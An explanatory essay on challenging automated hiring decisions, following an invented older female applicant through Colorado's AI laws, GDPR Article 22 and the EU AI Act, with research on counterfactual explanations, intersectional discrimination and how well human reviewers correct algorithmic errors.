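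The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit. The European Commission has separately proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR to clarify that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it.

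### One applicant under four laws

Vera, an invented 57-year-old applicant, applies to the employer whose screening model selects half of women and half of older applicants, but only 20% of older women. The model does not use age or sex. It gives Vera a low score because she took a five-year career break and gained her main qualification in 1991. Both details are correct. The software rejects her before any recruiter reads her application.

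The table assumes that each law is in force.

| | Colorado's 2024 law | Colorado's new act | GDPR, Article 22 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What Vera learns | Principal reasons and data used | The system's role; under the draft rules, also the main reasons and her score | How the system used her data | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| What a reviewer sees | Her file and her arguments | Her file, her evidence and the main factors behind the score | Her file and her arguments | No right to a review |
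| Who must change the model | The employer or developer, if reasonable care requires it | Nobody | Nobody | The developer, if the model breaches the act |

Correcting data does not help her under any of these laws, because her data are correct. She cannot have her score corrected under Colorado's new act either.

A review in Colorado might end quickly. The August draft gives the example of a shopper whose application for a store credit card is refused. The reviewer checks that the system worked properly, sees that the shopper's credit score was below the threshold, and confirms the refusal without examining the evidence again. Vera's model also works as its developer intended, so a reviewer could treat her case the same way.

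In another, more promising example in the draft, a tenant with a perfect record loses a lease because a model predicts missed rent. The data are correct, but the reviewer suspects a malfunction and has the system audited. If the audit finds one, the company can correct the system and run the decision again. The tenant's record gives the reviewer reason to suspect a malfunction, whereas Vera's file contains two ordinary reasons for a low score. The company must also meet a higher standard before refusing to review the tenant's case, because housing is a basic human need, and a job interview may not qualify as one.

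The draft also covers systems that used the wrong factors. The reviewer would then look at further evidence from the applicant and decide whether it changed the outcome. Vera could show that she had kept her skills up to date and might well get an interview, but the model would go on rejecting other women with similar histories.

European law may protect Vera's subgroup less than American law does. In *Parris v. Trinity College Dublin* (2016), the Court of Justice held that a combination of two protected attributes cannot establish discrimination if neither does so alone. The employer's model passes both single-attribute tests, so Vera's claim could fail. The developer could use the same reasoning to argue that the model does not produce prohibited discrimination, although the AI Act's reference to fundamental rights may be broad enough to defeat that argument.

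The federal appeals court that covers Colorado took the opposite view in *Frappied v. Affinity Blackhawk Gaming* (2020). Women over 40 had lost their jobs at a casino in the state, and the court let them claim discrimination against older women as a group. Vera could therefore bring the same kind of claim in Colorado, but she would need evidence about other applicants, which the new act does not require the employer to give her.

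### What contesting needs beyond an explanation

Many proposals for explaining automated decisions rely on counterfactual explanations, which describe a change to the input that would have changed the result. Vera, a rejected job applicant, might learn that she would have got an interview without the career break. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish using this information for recourse from using it for contestation. Recourse helps a person get a better decision next time and assumes that the first one was sound. Contestation challenges the first decision, so the person needs information that gives grounds for revoking it.

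Advising a person on recourse usually requires a different counterfactual from supporting a discrimination claim. Advice on recourse concerns things a person can do, such as taking a course, while a discrimination claim usually concerns things a person cannot change, such as age or race. Many counterfactuals can be true of the same decision, and a company that chooses which one to disclose has a motive to pick a harmless one.

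Discrimination based on a combination of attributes takes more tests to detect. Huang and Grote describe an applicant who would still have been rejected if only their race or only their gender had been different, but would have been interviewed as a white man. Checking every combination of three yes/no attributes takes seven tests, and checking every combination of ten takes 1,023. The 50 trial applications that Stewart proposes would let a person check five attributes, which take 31 tests, but not six, which take 63.

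Even a complete set might not help Vera. Changing only her sex would have no effect on a model that does not use it. She would have to change her career break and the date of her qualification, and then show that together these features act as a proxy for being an older woman. She cannot show this from her own application.

Huang and Grote therefore suggest letting people test several counterfactuals they choose themselves, with help from a case worker who knows the system and has seen earlier challenges. They acknowledge that this would cost more, and that repeated queries could reveal private data or allow someone to copy the model. For detecting discrimination, the case worker is probably more useful than the counterfactual tests, because someone who had handled ten cases like Vera's might notice what the applicants had in common.

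Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, are more sceptical of explanations. Suppose a lender's explanation shows that asking for a larger loan would have raised an applicant's chance of approval. This absurd-looking result suggests that the model makes mistakes about people somewhat like the applicant, but it does not show that the model was wrong about this applicant. The researchers prove similar limits for three common methods of explanation, even when the person's intuition about what is absurd is correct.

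They argue that three other kinds of evidence can justify reversing a decision. The first is evidence of an error in the data, which Vera does not have. The second is relevant information that the model did not use, such as recent work missing from her application form. The third is disagreement among equally good models. Suppose the employer trains 100 models that perform equally well and differ only in arbitrary choices made in training, and 30 of them would select Vera. Whichever answer is right, at least 30 models are wrong about her, so a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong.

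Disagreement among models would be a good reason to review a borderline case, but it is a poor test for discrimination. If all 100 models learned from the same biased hiring records, they might all reject Vera, and there would be no disagreement to measure. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately set discrimination aside and ask only whether a decision is wrong by the decision-maker's own standards.

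In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), the legal scholars Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban classify systems for challenging decisions by whether they use precise rules or open-ended standards, and by whether they offer only a procedure or also establish substantive rights. Article 22 of the GDPR gives a right to contest but hardly describes how a challenge should work. Colorado's draft rules are much more precise about deadlines, reviewers and records. Neither defines a decision as wrong if the model disadvantages the applicant's subgroup, so Vera could lose a challenge even if the reviewer followed the procedure perfectly.

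Kaminski and Urban argue for a right to contest individual decisions in addition to regulation of whole systems. They see this right as a modern form of due process, which protects a person's dignity as well as correcting mistakes. Protecting dignity is a good reason to give Vera a hearing even if her case never improves the model.

A rejected applicant in Europe may also get some help proving discrimination. In 2012 the Court of Justice considered the case of Galina Meister, who suspected that a German company had rejected her because of her sex, age and ethnic origin. It held that she had no right to know whether the company had hired someone else, but that a court deciding whether to presume discrimination could consider the company's refusal to disclose anything.

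### Whether reviewers correct the errors

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 such policies and concludes that most people cannot do what the policies ask of them. They judge the quality of recommendations poorly, accepting bad ones and overriding good ones. In an earlier experiment by Green and Yiling Chen, people who saw a risk score for criminal defendants still predicted less accurately than the score alone, and the score pushed them towards high-risk predictions more for Black defendants than for white ones. Green also argues that human oversight lets governments justify using faulty systems and blame the overseer when something goes wrong.

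More recent evidence on hiring supports this, including the experiment in which American volunteers followed biased recommendations. In 2025, researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a larger experiment in which about 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy made simulated hiring and lending decisions. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one.

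The best evidence on the other side comes from a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made the county's software show them some wrong risk scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found that staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when its score was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) later found that staff reduced the gap between the shares of Black and white children investigated to 9 percentage points, from the 20 it would have been if they had always followed the software.

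Unlike many reviewers, these workers were experienced, could consult other records and had details from the caller that the software did not use. The studies show that human review can correct errors under good conditions, which is compatible with Green's finding that policies seldom ensure those conditions. Colorado's requirements for training, authority and primary evidence are therefore sensible. Telling a reviewer not to default to the output is less useful, because people who defer to a system often do not realise it.

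Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that its proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review before launch. Johann Laux replied in 2023 that institutions can also be designed on the assumption that overseers will fail, for example by having several people decide together and by checking the overseers themselves. Cohen and colleagues (2023), writing about medicine, propose keeping humans out of routine decisions and involving them only on appeal. This might suit hiring, because a reviewer with a few contested cases has more time for each and has the applicant's evidence as well as the score. But it relies on the people harmed to appeal.

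Even excellent reviewers would do little to reduce the disparity in Vera's case. The employer's model rejected 80 of 100 older women. If eight of them asked for a review and four won, the selection rate for older women would rise from 20% to 24%, and their impact ratio compared with older men would rise from 25% to 30%. For the ratio to reach four-fifths, 44 of the 80 rejected women would have to win.

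A run of successful reviews could still reveal the fault if somebody counted them. Colorado's draft rules would require the employer to record the result of each review and the reviewer's reasons, but not the applicant's age or sex. From January 2028, the attorney general must publish yearly figures on enforcement actions and how long companies were given to fix violations. The act does not require figures on how many people asked for a review or how many decisions reviewers reversed.
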